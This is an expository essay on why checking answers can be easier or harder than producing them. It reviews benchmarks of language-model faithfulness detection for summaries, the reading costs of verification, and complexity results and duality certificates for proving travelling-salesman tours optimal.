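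A more direct check supports the same conclusion. Depending on the benchmark, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models classified as unfaithful. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and found 61 to be unfaithful. A detector that scores well by agreeing with such labels may have learned to accept summaries with an occasional error.

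But the strict rule requires a very accurate checker. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one supported claim in ten, and its mistakes are independent. It will accept a faithful summary of 20 claims only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To accept it 90% of the time, the checker could wrongly reject only about one supported claim in 200.

### How well models judge support

Researchers often score automatic detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. A detector that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

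The best detector on FaithBench in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo, scored only 58%. Bao and colleagues chose the benchmark's summaries because popular detectors disagreed on them, so the low score doesn't mean that detectors were useless on ordinary summaries.

A year later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84.0% on FaithBench for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4o, which had scored 56% in the original test, reached 79.5%. Most of GPT-4o's gain came from adding to its instructions errors that people had marked in other summaries of the same passage. This nearly gives the model the answers, so it would help much less with a new document.

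LLM-AggreFact is a broader test. Its original version combines ten datasets from news, meetings, medicine and other fields, with about 13,000 claims in the test set. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, ranging from 59% on questions written by experts to 88% on the easiest dataset. The best version of MiniCheck scored 74.7% with only 770 million parameters. Judging whether the sources supported all the claims in the test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with MiniCheck, but both models were wrong about a quarter of the time.

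Later models do better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on an expanded LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, a dataset whose claims each draw on several facts. The average score was 76.1 for GPT-4o, 82.1 for o3 and 83.0 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 when it answered immediately and 84.4 when it reasoned first, so part of the difficulty lies in reasoning that an immediate answer skips. The paper's own model, also called FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and was trained for this task. It did better than both o3 and the more recent GPT-5.2.

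Bad labels account for some of the remaining errors. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels in their collection and removed the debatable claims, F1, another way of balancing the two kinds of claim, rose from 72.7 to 85.4 for OpenAI's o1 and from 76.0 to 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new scores may be a little too high, because people rechecked only the claims where at least one of the four models had disagreed with the label, and so would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with.

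Models are still worse than people at checking the faithfulness of claims from meetings. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of two annotators on facts from meeting summaries. For faithfulness, the model's kappa with the two annotators was 0.62 and 0.57, lower than their agreement with each other. It judged completeness as well as a person, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.71.

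Together, these results support a weaker version of the premise. Once someone has found the passage, most judgments are quick and most people agree on them. But for perhaps one claim in ten, pointing to the passage won't help because careful readers disagree even after reading it, a problem that never arises in checking a three-colouring.

### Ambiguous words and NP-completeness

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proves that checking a certain kind of statement about its own meaning is NP-complete. The statement lists ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. It asserts that some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint, and the problem is to decide whether that is true.

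In Young's example, an AI system has instructions to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. The terms could mean the following:

- "Helpful" could mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations.

One constraint is that a system that does what users ask must record conversations, because it needs the history. Another is that a system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Of the 2³ = 8 combinations, one that works is to serve users' best interests, correct misconceptions and not share data.

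The proof turns any logical formula into a problem of this kind. Each true-or-false variable becomes a term with two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint. The terms can be given consistent meanings exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Young concludes that a system that responds quickly to complicated rules can't have checked its understanding of them completely, but this doesn't follow for any particular set of rules. The result is about the worst case as the number of terms grows, and it implies slowness only if P ≠ NP. A computer can go through eight combinations almost instantly. The problem is also in NP, so a system that already has a consistent set of meanings can check it quickly. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case because attackers look for it. The point about attackers is fair, but Young would still have to show that real instructions contain hard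 instances, because the proof constructs them from formulas.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary claims. It concerns whether any consistent reading exists, and almost every summary has one, whereas the checker wants to know whether the source supports a claim as its readers will understand it. Ambiguities in ordinary prose also tend to be independent. If each of 20 claims has one term with two meanings, and the choices don't affect each other, the checker has 40 readings to compare with the source rather than 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. A contract with dozens of terms defined by reference to one another would be closer to the hard case, though the checker could still ask for plainer wording.

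Young describes a second problem, closer to the one annotators face, which is whether all the consistent readings agree on the terms that matter. Two valid readings that differ on those terms are enough to show disagreement, as when one annotator takes "1000" as exact and another takes it as rounded. Showing that a claim has only one reasonable reading requires ruling out all the others, and ordinary prose doesn't list them.

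## How much of the source a checker must read

Suppose a summary of a 300-page drug trial report says that the report mentions no side effects. A checker who skips even one page can be fooled, just as one who skips a bit can be fooled by a claim that a row of bits contains no 1s. If the checker skips page 212, the other 299 pages look the same whether or not that page mentions a rash. This *adversary argument* applies even if nobody has tampered with the report.

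Reading pages at random is a poor way to find a problem that appears on only one page. A checker who reads 30 of the 300 pages will miss it 90% of the time, and would have to read 270 to bring that down to 10%. Sampling works better when the problem recurs. If ten pages mention side effects, a checker who reads 30 at random misses all ten only 34% of the time.

The argument assumes that any page might mention a side effect. If all of the report's side effects are in one chapter, the checker needs to read only that chapter, but has to trust that it includes them all.

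Someone who only wants to write a faithful summary of a 300-page report can read ten pages and report what they say, with a small risk that another page corrects them. A checker who wants to rule out such a correction has to read all 300 pages, which is far more than the writer read. The writer couldn't honestly claim that no other page corrects the summary without reading the whole report either, but the writer doesn't have to make that claim. The writer and the checker read about the same amount when the writer wants to include what matters most, because that also requires reading the whole report.

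### Counting the tokens

Language models read and write text in pieces called *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose the source has 100,000 tokens, or roughly 300 pages, and the summary has 500 tokens, which make 20 claims of 25 tokens each. The writer reads the source and generates the summary. A checker has several options:

| Job | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| Write the summary | 100,000 |
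| Check all 20 claims in one reading of the source | 100,500 |
| Read the source again for each claim | 2,000,500 |
| Compare each claim with a 100-token quotation | 2,500 |

AI companies usually charge more for tokens that a model generates than for tokens that it reads. If the price is five times as high, reading the 100,000-token source and writing a 500-token summary costs as much as reading 102,500 tokens. Reading the source and the summary once and giving a 20-token verdict costs as much as reading 100,600, which is less than 2% cheaper. Generating 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would roughly double the cost of either task.

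Comparing claims with quotations takes one-fortieth as much reading as checking them against the source, but it establishes less, as the claim that the footbridge could carry 400 people showed.

Checking can also cost far more than writing. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five language models summarize 26 books, producing 130 summaries for $288. They then had two of the models check 723 claims from summaries of seven of the shorter books, sending the whole book with each claim. This cost $720 with GPT-4-Turbo and $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus, or $1.00 and $1.48 per claim. At those rates, checking a summary with 20 claims costs about 11 times as much as having the same model write one. Prices have changed since 2024, but the ratio comes mainly from rereading the book for each claim. Checking all the claims in one reading would have avoided most of the cost, though a model judging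 20 claims at once may make more mistakes.

### When checking is cheaper than writing

A checker who already knows the source can skip most of the reading, so Kim and colleagues hired people who had read the books for pleasure. Each annotator earned $200 for judging five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours. The books averaged about 94,000 words, so reading one first would have added around six hours.

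Even though these readers already knew the book, they needed more than five minutes per claim. They spent part of that time finding quotations and writing explanations. One annotator could tell right away whether a claim like "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but had trouble finding a passage that proved it.

At most five of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful, so a checker who stopped at the first error would rarely have needed to finish the book. As models write better summaries, checkers will have to read to the end more often.

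A checker can also judge many summaries after one reading. If it reads the 100,000-token source once and judges ten summaries, the total is 105,000 tokens, or 10,500 per summary. Checking then takes fewer tokens than writing only if the summaries come from different writers, since a single writer could also produce all ten from one reading.

A checker can read the source in advance and keep an index of it. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, split 16 novels into pieces of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the key facts in each piece, more than 22,000 in all. Eight models then read whole novels and wrote over 5,000 short summaries, each answering a question about one piece. To check a summary, GPT-4o read only that piece and its list of facts. It agreed with experts more than 90% of the time,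 and the checks cost up to 25 times less than with a standard automatic evaluator.

This works because the checker knows in advance which piece each question is about. A checker that reads only that piece would miss a correction in another chapter, and a true detail from another chapter might look unsupported. An index also helps only with questions that its maker foresaw. If an index to the drug trial report leaves out side effects, the checker can't conclude from it that there were none.

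An index can also help with writing claims. *CLIPPER* (2025) compresses each book into chapter outlines and a summary, then uses these to generate true and false claims about the book. Training on 19,000 such claims raised one open model's accuracy at checking claims about books from 28% to 76%.

Checking is also easier than writing when the hard part of writing is choosing what to say and how to word it. A diplomat might spend a week condensing a ten-page treaty into two sentences that both sides will accept, but anyone can compare those sentences with the treaty in an hour. Similarly, if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, generating 50 drafts of a 500-token summary costs more than having a checker read the 100,000-token source.

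### How much of a book a claim depends on

The adversary argument is about the worst case, but many real claims depend on much less than the whole source. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much. Readers of 67 books, nearly all of them recent novels, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The collection, called NoCha, cost $3,330. Other people who had read the same books checked 152 of the claims for less than $2 per claim and agreed with the original label on 148 (97.4%).

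For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book someone would need in order to tell which claim was true:

- One or two sentences were enough for 12.4%.
- A longer passage was enough for 39.7%.
- The other 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book.

About half of these pairs have a short certificate, meaning someone could settle them by pointing to one passage. No single passage settles the pairs in the last group, though they don't necessarily depend on every page.

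Kim and colleagues found similar errors in real summaries. Of 205 unfaithful claims, 37% directly contradicted something in the book, while 50% required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary of the novel *Yellowface*, the character Patricia confronts June. The annotator rejected this claim because the confrontation never happens in the book, which no single passage can show.

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which local evidence is even less useful. Annotators judged whether 795 invented backstories for characters were consistent with the novels they came from, and 88% of the cases required evidence from several parts of the book. Of the 361 inconsistent backstories, only 94 contradicted a particular detail. In one backstory, Faria, the prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studies an Indian medical text that becomes the basis for his later expertise in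 poisons. The annotators rejected it partly because he shows no such expertise anywhere in the novel. They took about ten minutes per case even though they had read the books several times. The task was designed to require the whole book, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary summaries.

### Giving a model less to read

If one passage settles half of the claims, a model might save a lot of reading by searching for that passage. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with a standard method that ranks excerpts by the words they share with the claim. GPT-4o judged each claim from the top 5, 25 or 50 excerpts, and in a separate test from the whole book. Here are the percentages that it got right:

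| Text read | True claims | False claims | Both claims in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5 | 81.7 | 44.1 |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7 | 79.6 | 49.7 |
| Whole book | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |

Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. With only five excerpts, GPT-4o rejected most claims, true or false, so its 90% accuracy on false claims doesn't mean it found the errors. Reading more mainly helped it confirm true claims.

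GPT-4o did nearly as well with 50 excerpts, which made up an average of 17% of a book, as it did with the whole book, although the last row covers only the 617 pairs about books short enough for it to read. Most of the benefit was for claims with short certificates. With 50 excerpts, it got 73% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to check them, but only 41% when the pair depended on the whole book.

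GPT-4o was right on about 77% of single claims, compared with 97.4% for the human readers, a gap of about 20 points. GPT-4o's 55.8% is not comparable with the human figure because it counts pairs of claims.

Searching for excerpts worked much worse on real summaries. Kim and colleagues scored models on how well they found unfaithful claims, using F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.25 with five short passages and 0.39 with the whole book, and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book. Calling every claim unfaithful would have scored 0.17. GPT-4-Turbo scored only 0.26 when given the quotations that the human annotators had picked, probably because many of them made little sense out of context. For example, a quotation about what "she" did is little help if the checker doesn't know who "she" is.

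Giving a model more text than it needs can also make its checking less accurate. When Karpinska and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a whole collection of short stories instead of only the story a claim was about, its accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 points. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models check facts less accurately as the input gets longer, and that their accuracy depends on where the evidence appears in the input.

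Newer methods try to avoid both problems by scanning the whole text and then concentrating on part of it. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick out the passages of a book that might matter, which still requires reading every segment, and a second model to answer from those passages alone. The pair judged 61.3% of claims from NoCha correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, two inexpensive commercial models that worked directly from the book, scored 64.9% and 60.4%.

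*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks each claim twice. A model first compares the claim with separate pieces of the source, then checks it against the entire source, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. Even a claim that one piece clearly supports gets the second check, because the surrounding text may change what that piece means.

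*LongNovel* (2026) tests a version that uses less reading, in which the model goes back to the full text only if part of a summary fails the first check. An unsupported claim triggers this second check, but a claim that another chapter overrides may pass the first one. On sources of about 100,000 tokens, each check took about 59,000 tokens. That is less than sending the whole text for every part of the summary, but two checks take more tokens than reading the source once. GPT-5.2-chat reached a balanced accuracy of 75% this way, against 74% when it read everything at once.

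DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67% when they read sources of that length in full. Each model judged only 100 summaries, so these figures could easily be off by about eight points. On 16,000-token sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored higher, at 75.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly lower, at 78.5%. So longer sources don't make every model a worse checker, although *Too Long, Didn’t Model* (2026) found that none of seven models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens. Stronger models have since come out.

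In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the cases where a summary put events in the wrong order. One passage is usually enough to expose a wrong number, but showing that two events are in the wrong order may require passages from chapters far apart.

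## Checking that an answer is allowed and checking that it is the best

An answer can meet every requirement of a task and still be worse than another answer. For example, a faithful summary of the right length may leave out something more important than anything in it. An answer is *feasible* if it meets the stated requirements, and *optimal* if it is also at least as good as every other feasible answer.

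In the *travelling salesman problem*, a salesman has to visit each of *n* cities once and return to the start, and wants the shortest such *tour*. If the tour only has to be shorter than 1,000 km, a checker can confirm that it includes every city, add up the legs and compare the total with 1,000 km. This takes about one addition per leg. But the claim that a tour is the shortest covers all (*n* − 1)!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities.

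### Three questions about a tour

The question "Is there a tour no longer than B?" is in NP, with the tour as the certificate, and it is also NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a road network allows a round trip through every town exactly once. To turn this into a tour question, we can set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. With 30 towns, a tour of length 30 exists exactly when the round trip does.

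Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that deciding whether a given tour is a shortest one is coNP-complete. They first showed that the round-trip problem stays NP-complete even when we are given a one-way route through all the towns, with no road joining its two ends. Under the same distances, closing up that route gives a tour with 29 legs of length 1 and one of length 2, for a total of 31. Any shorter tour must have length 30 and so be a round trip by road. A fast way to tell whether 31 is the shortest possible length would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

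This result is easy to miss. In 2014, after disagreeing with another blogger about whether the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, Lance Fortnow asked other theorists how hard it is to check that a tour is the shortest. De Biasi (2014) answered with a new proof in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, and only then learned of the 1977 proof.

"Is the shortest tour exactly B long?" combines the other two questions. A "yes" answer requires both a tour of length B and a proof that no tour is shorter. Problems that combine an NP question and a coNP question in this way form a class called DP, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1984) studied in *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)*. The exact-length question is DP-complete.

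| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tour no longer than B? | One such tour | A proof that every tour is longer | NP-complete |
| Is this tour a shortest one? | A proof that no tour is shorter | One shorter tour | coNP-complete |
| Is the shortest tour exactly B long? | A tour of length B and a proof that no tour is shorter | A shorter tour, or a proof that every tour is longer | DP-complete |

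These results assume that distances are whole numbers. Straight-line distances usually involve square roots, and it isn't obvious how many decimal places a checker needs to compare a sum of square roots with 1,000. *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1976) therefore rounds distances down to whole numbers and shows that the first question is still NP-complete for points on a flat map.

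### A short proof that nothing is better

Some problems do have short certificates of optimality. Suppose we want to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as possible, where *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 3, and neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The point (3, 1) is feasible and gives 11. To prove that no feasible point does better, add twice the first constraint to the second:

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

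The certificate is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1. Other multipliers may give a weaker bound. For example, 3 and 0 give 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 12, which proves only that 3*x* + 2*y* is at most 12.

Multipliers *u* and *v* give a valid bound if neither is negative and the combined left-hand side is at least 3*x* + 2*y*. A negative multiplier would reverse the inequality, and the second condition requires *u* + *v* ≥ 3 and *u* ≥ 2. The bound is then 4*u* + 3*v*, so the best bound is the smallest value of 4*u* + 3*v* for multipliers that meet these conditions.

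A problem like this, with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise under linear constraints, is a *linear program*. The search for the best multipliers is a linear program too, called the *dual*. In general, the two problems are:

- Maximise *c*·*x*, where A*x* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0.
- Minimise *b*·*u*, where Aᵀ*u* ≥ *c* and *u* ≥ 0.

Any feasible *x* and *u* satisfy *c*·*x* ≤ *u*·A*x* ≤ *b*·*u*. This property, *weak duality*, makes the certificate sound. *Strong duality* makes it complete, because whenever the first problem has an optimal solution, so does the second, and the two optimal values are equal. A checker therefore only has to confirm that *x* and *u* are feasible and that *c*·*x* = *b*·*u*. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that someone could find such a solution on a powerful computer and check it on a phone.

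Linear programs can also be solved in polynomial time, so a checker without the multipliers can find the best answer itself. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programs whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. It settles a question that Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

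### Proving that a tour is the shortest

A tour either uses a leg or doesn't, whereas a linear program would allow half a leg. But a lower bound on length that holds when fractions are allowed also holds for real tours, so duality can still provide one.

If four cities lie at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, circles of radius 5 km around them touch but don't overlap. Every tour travels at least 5 km inside each circle to reach the city and another 5 km to leave, so no tour is shorter than 4 × 10 = 40 km. Going round the square takes exactly 40 km, so that tour is optimal. The radii are the multipliers in this proof.

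Circles alone can give a very weak bound. If two villages are 100 km apart and each has three houses 2 km from one another, circles of radius 1 km show only that a tour takes at least 12 km. Two separate 6 km loops, one around each village, would total 12 km, but they don't form a single tour. Adding the constraint that at least two legs must cross between the villages raises the bound to 12 + 2 × 98 = 208 km, because each crossing covers at least 98 km outside the circles. If two houses in each village directly face two in the other, there is a tour of exactly that length.

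In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach to find the shortest tour of 49 cities in the United States. Their proof that no tour was shorter fitted in a single figure, and a reader could check it by hand.

Every group of cities has a constraint like the one for the villages, and usually only a few of these constraints matter. But in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) construct maps where any proof that uses only these constraints needs exponentially many of them. The running time of Concorde, the leading program for the problem, grows exponentially with the size of these maps.

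### The tour of 85,900 cities

*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known large certificate of this kind, for a tour through 85,900 points from a chip design at Bell Laboratories. The tour is 142,382,641 units long, and 18,312 constraints prove that no tour is shorter than about 142,381,678.

The proof closes the remaining gap of 963 units by splitting the problem into cases. A tour crosses the boundary around any group of cities an even number of times, so it crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. Each split creates one case for each of these conditions, and every tour belongs to exactly one of the final cases. For each final case, the certificate includes multipliers that prove a lower bound above 142,382,640. Since all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

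Finding the proof took more than 136 years of processor time, while checking it took 568.9 hours (about 24 days), roughly 2,000 times less. The certificate is a 32-megabyte file. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and doesn't have to solve any linear programs. Its arithmetic has no rounding errors, so inaccurate multipliers can weaken a bound but never make it false.

Nearly all of those 24 days were spent confirming that 826 unusual constraints hold for every tour, which meant solving a small travelling salesman problem for each. Everything else took less than half an hour. Applegate and colleagues could have included proofs for these constraints as well, but the file would have been much larger.

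Finding an optimal tour can be much easier than proving that it is optimal. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports that Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, found a tour that would take 178 days to walk the day after he received the data. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about two more months.

Without a proof, even a long-standing record may not be optimal. One of the university's challenges is a tour of every registered populated place in the world, plus several Antarctic research bases. The record set in February 2021 lasted until October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata found a tour 44 metres shorter, out of about 7.5 million kilometres.

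### How far an answer can be from the best

For many purposes a tour doesn't have to be optimal, and a lower bound can show how close it is. If a tour has length T and no tour is shorter than L, then T exceeds the optimum by at most

(T − L) / L.

For the 85,900 cities, the lower bound of 142,381,678 proves that the tour is within 0.0007% of the shortest possible length. This bound was available before anyone split the problem into cases, and it provides almost all of the certainty that a delivery company would want.

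A simpler bound uses the shortest road network that connects all the cities, which a program can find quickly. Removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that still connects every city, so no tour can be shorter than this shortest network. If the network is 600 km long, a 900 km tour is at most 50% longer than the shortest tour.

The same network also gives a tour. Walking every road in both directions takes 1,200 km and visits every city. The salesman can skip any city he has already visited, which doesn't lengthen the walk as long as the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour. The resulting tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one. By 1976 Nicos Christofides had a method that, under the same condition, guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest.

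Without that condition, even a rough guarantee can be hard to check. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz prove that for any fixed percentage, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given tour is longer than the shortest one by more than that percentage. They use the 30 towns again but make each missing road much longer. If each missing road has length 32, the known tour has length 29 + 32 = 61. If a round trip by road exists, its length is 30, which is less than half of 61. If none exists, every tour uses a missing road and has length at least 61. So the known tour is either more than 100% too long or optimal, and deciding which means solving the round-trip problem.

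A town might want to post as few guards as possible at its junctions, with a guard on at least one end of every street. If no two of 50 streets share a junction, the town needs at least 50 guards. If each remaining street shares a junction with one of those 50, guards at all 100 ends will cover the town. The list of 50 streets then certifies that 100 guards are at most twice the minimum. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that guaranteeing a solution within any fixed factor below two of the minimum is NP-hard.

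### Whether language models can check optimality

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* that language models cannot check answers like these. A model produces each token in a *forward pass*, a fixed sequence of calculations on the text so far. They estimate that this takes about N²·*d* operations for N tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, whatever the text is about. They reason that a model cannot do a task that needs more operations than this, and that checking that a tour is the shortest is such a task because it requires comparing the tour with every other. Their theorem is that a model or agent given a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is less than N, "will unavoidably hallucinate".

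A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" in a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. The time hierarchy theorem, which Sikka and Sikka cite, therefore guarantees that there are problems it can't solve on every long input. But the theorem doesn't show that checking a tour is one of them, and a model that fails on some inputs may still be right on many others.

The limit is also higher than the theorem implies. Since *n* is less than N, *n*³ can exceed N²·*d* only if *n* is greater than *d*, which is 3,072 for the small Llama model that Sikka and Sikka ran. They measured 109 billion operations for a 17-token prompt, while N²·*d* gives less than a million. Most of the work on short prompts is multiplication by the model's roughly three billion weights, which the formula leaves out. For comparison, a standard method that builds up the shortest routes through larger and larger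 groups of cities solves a 20-city problem in roughly 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps. The number of operations therefore doesn't rule out solving it in one pass, though a trained model may still be unable to do so.

A more basic problem is that Sikka and Sikka measure a task's difficulty by a slow way of doing it. One of their examples is counting the possible strings of *k* tokens when there are *n* different tokens. They treat this as taking about *n*ᵏ steps, but the answer is *n*ᵏ, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

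Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices A and B takes about *n*³ steps by the schoolbook method. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a method whose time grows about as fast as *n*²·²⁵. Checking a proposed product C is faster still. The checker picks a random column *v* of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(B*v*) equals C*v*. Each test takes about 3*n*² multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time, so 20 independent tests will miss an error less than once in a million.

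For the travelling salesman problem, they assume that the checker may not use bounds or heuristics, which excludes every certificate described above. The University of Waterloo complains that the press makes a similar mistake, as in a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. The number of possible tours of the Korean bars has more than 367,000 digits, but nobody had to check every tour to prove which was the shortest.

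A model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass for each token, and each pass can use what earlier ones wrote. Each pass is still limited, but a long calculation can consist entirely of easy steps. Someone multiplying two 50-digit numbers on paper never has to do more at once than multiply two digits and carry. Sikka and Sikka doubt that writing out reasoning helps, partly because of the limit on each pass and partly because models can't write enough tokens. The second reason is right for some tasks. Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes more than a million moves, so writing them all out takes at least that many tokens. Proving that the 40 km tour of the square is optimal takes a few lines, but the certificate for 85,900 cities involves 3.7 billion pairs of cities, far too many to go through in writing.

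The limit on a forward pass hardly matters for a model that can run code, because the program does the computation. Such a model could run the 6,646-line checker on that certificate, and it may also be able to prove optimality without being given a certificate. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes tests by the researcher Dmitry Rybin on open problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection in optimisation. One was a packing problem. A commercial program had found a solution to it in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads, but nobody had proved that the solution was optimal. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proved it in 20 minutes, and proved optimality for two other problems in 11 and 34 minutes.

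On a fourth problem it made no progress in 150 minutes. Some optimality claims are hard for any checker, whether or not it uses forward passes. Checking that a tour is optimal, given only the tour, is coNP-complete whether the checker is a person, a conventional program or a language model. Concorde, which has no forward pass, fails on Vercesi and Buchanan's maps.

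## Why the adequacy of a summary is hard to check

Because an adequate summary has to keep what matters most, calling a summary adequate is an optimality claim, like calling a tour the shortest. There is a simple argument that nothing could certify it:

1. A summary is adequate only if no other summary of the same length keeps more of what matters.
2. Comparing two summaries requires weights for how much each fact matters.
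3. People rarely agree on the weights.
4. So no certificate can settle whether a summary is adequate.

Each premise is true only up to a point. Readers often don't need the best possible summary. A doctor taking over a patient needs the diagnosis, the medication and the allergies, and a note with all three may be good enough even if a better one exists. Adequacy is then closer to feasibility, and a checker can look for the three items. The first premise matters more when space is so limited that including one fact means omitting another.

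### Choosing two sentences

Suppose a writer has room for two sentences about the footbridge, and its readers agree on how much four facts matter:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| *a*: the bridge is shut | 5 |
| *b*: two supports have cracks | 4 |
| *c*: it cost £2 million | 3 |
| *d*: about 900 people a day used it | 3 |

The writer has drafted three sentences:

1. "In September inspectors found cracks in two supports and closed the bridge." This covers *a* and *b*, worth 9.
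2. "The bridge, which cost £2 million, is shut." This covers *a* and *c*, worth 8.
3. "Two supports of the bridge, which about 900 people a day used, have cracks." This covers *b* and *d*, worth 7.

A fact counts only once, even if both sentences mention it. A writer who picks the heaviest sentence first will pick sentence 1. Either of the others then adds only 3, for a total of 12, but sentences 2 and 3 together cover all four facts, for a total of 15.

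With agreed weights, the better pair is a refuting witness against the claim that the first pair is adequate, and anyone can check it by adding the weights. There is also a certificate that no pair of these sentences is worth more than 15. Sentence 1 is worth 9 and neither of the others adds more than 3 to it, so all three together are worth at most 9 + 3 + 3 = 15, and no pair can be worth more than all three. The four weights also add up to 15, so no other wording could be worth more. This second bound is of little use for a 300-page report, because no short summary can cover everything in it.

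The witness and the certificate both depend on the weights, but the certificate depends on them less. If a reader doesn't care how many people used the bridge, *d* has a weight of 0, both pairs are worth 12, and the witness fails. The certificate still holds, because sentences 2 and 3 cover all four facts and so are a best choice for any non-negative weights. But it fails if a fact outside the list matters. Sentence 1 also gives the month when the bridge closed. If an insurer gives that fact a weight of 4, sentences 1 and 2 are worth 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 16, and sentences 2 and 3 are still worth 15.

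The example also shows that the second premise is too strong. Sentences 2 and 3 cover every fact that sentences 1 and 2 cover, plus one more, so anyone who cares only about the four listed facts can see that they are at least as good without knowing the weights. Rough agreement about the weights is often enough too. If a summary gives the month the bridge opened but omits that it is shut, a critic can propose replacing the first fact with the second, and the reader only has to agree that the closure matters more.

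### Hard to compute and not specified

Even with agreed weights, finding the best summary can be hard. Finding it would be easy if every fact took up the same space and a writer could include each one independently of the others. The writer would take the heaviest facts, and a checker would only have to compare the lightest fact in the summary with the heaviest one left out.

The difficulty is that a sentence can cover several facts, and different sentences can cover the same fact. Suppose a town wants to guard every street by posting guards at junctions. Each street represents a fact, and each junction represents a sentence that covers the facts for the streets meeting there. Deciding whether a given number of guards is enough is NP-complete, so deciding whether that many sentences can cover every fact is NP-complete too. In 2007, Ryan McDonald showed that a closely related problem is NP-hard.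 In that problem, a program chooses sentences for their relevance, with a penalty for overlap and a limit on length.

These are worst-case results about long inputs. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three sentences from a 30-sentence news article, and a computer can score them all almost instantly.

More computing power doesn't help if nobody has specified what to compute. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that buyers often can't tell what is wrong with a product because they don't know what to pay attention to. A commenter on the post discusses a shopper who wants the refrigerator that best fits their long-term values. The shopper can't write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass, and the commenter concludes that the problem is outside NP.

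One reply is that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting the settings that make a logical formula true is such a problem. Theorists think even checking the count is hard, but trying every setting would eventually produce it. Nobody can describe even a slow way to find the best refrigerator. If the shopper had a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, the problem would be easy, because a program could score each one and pick the highest.

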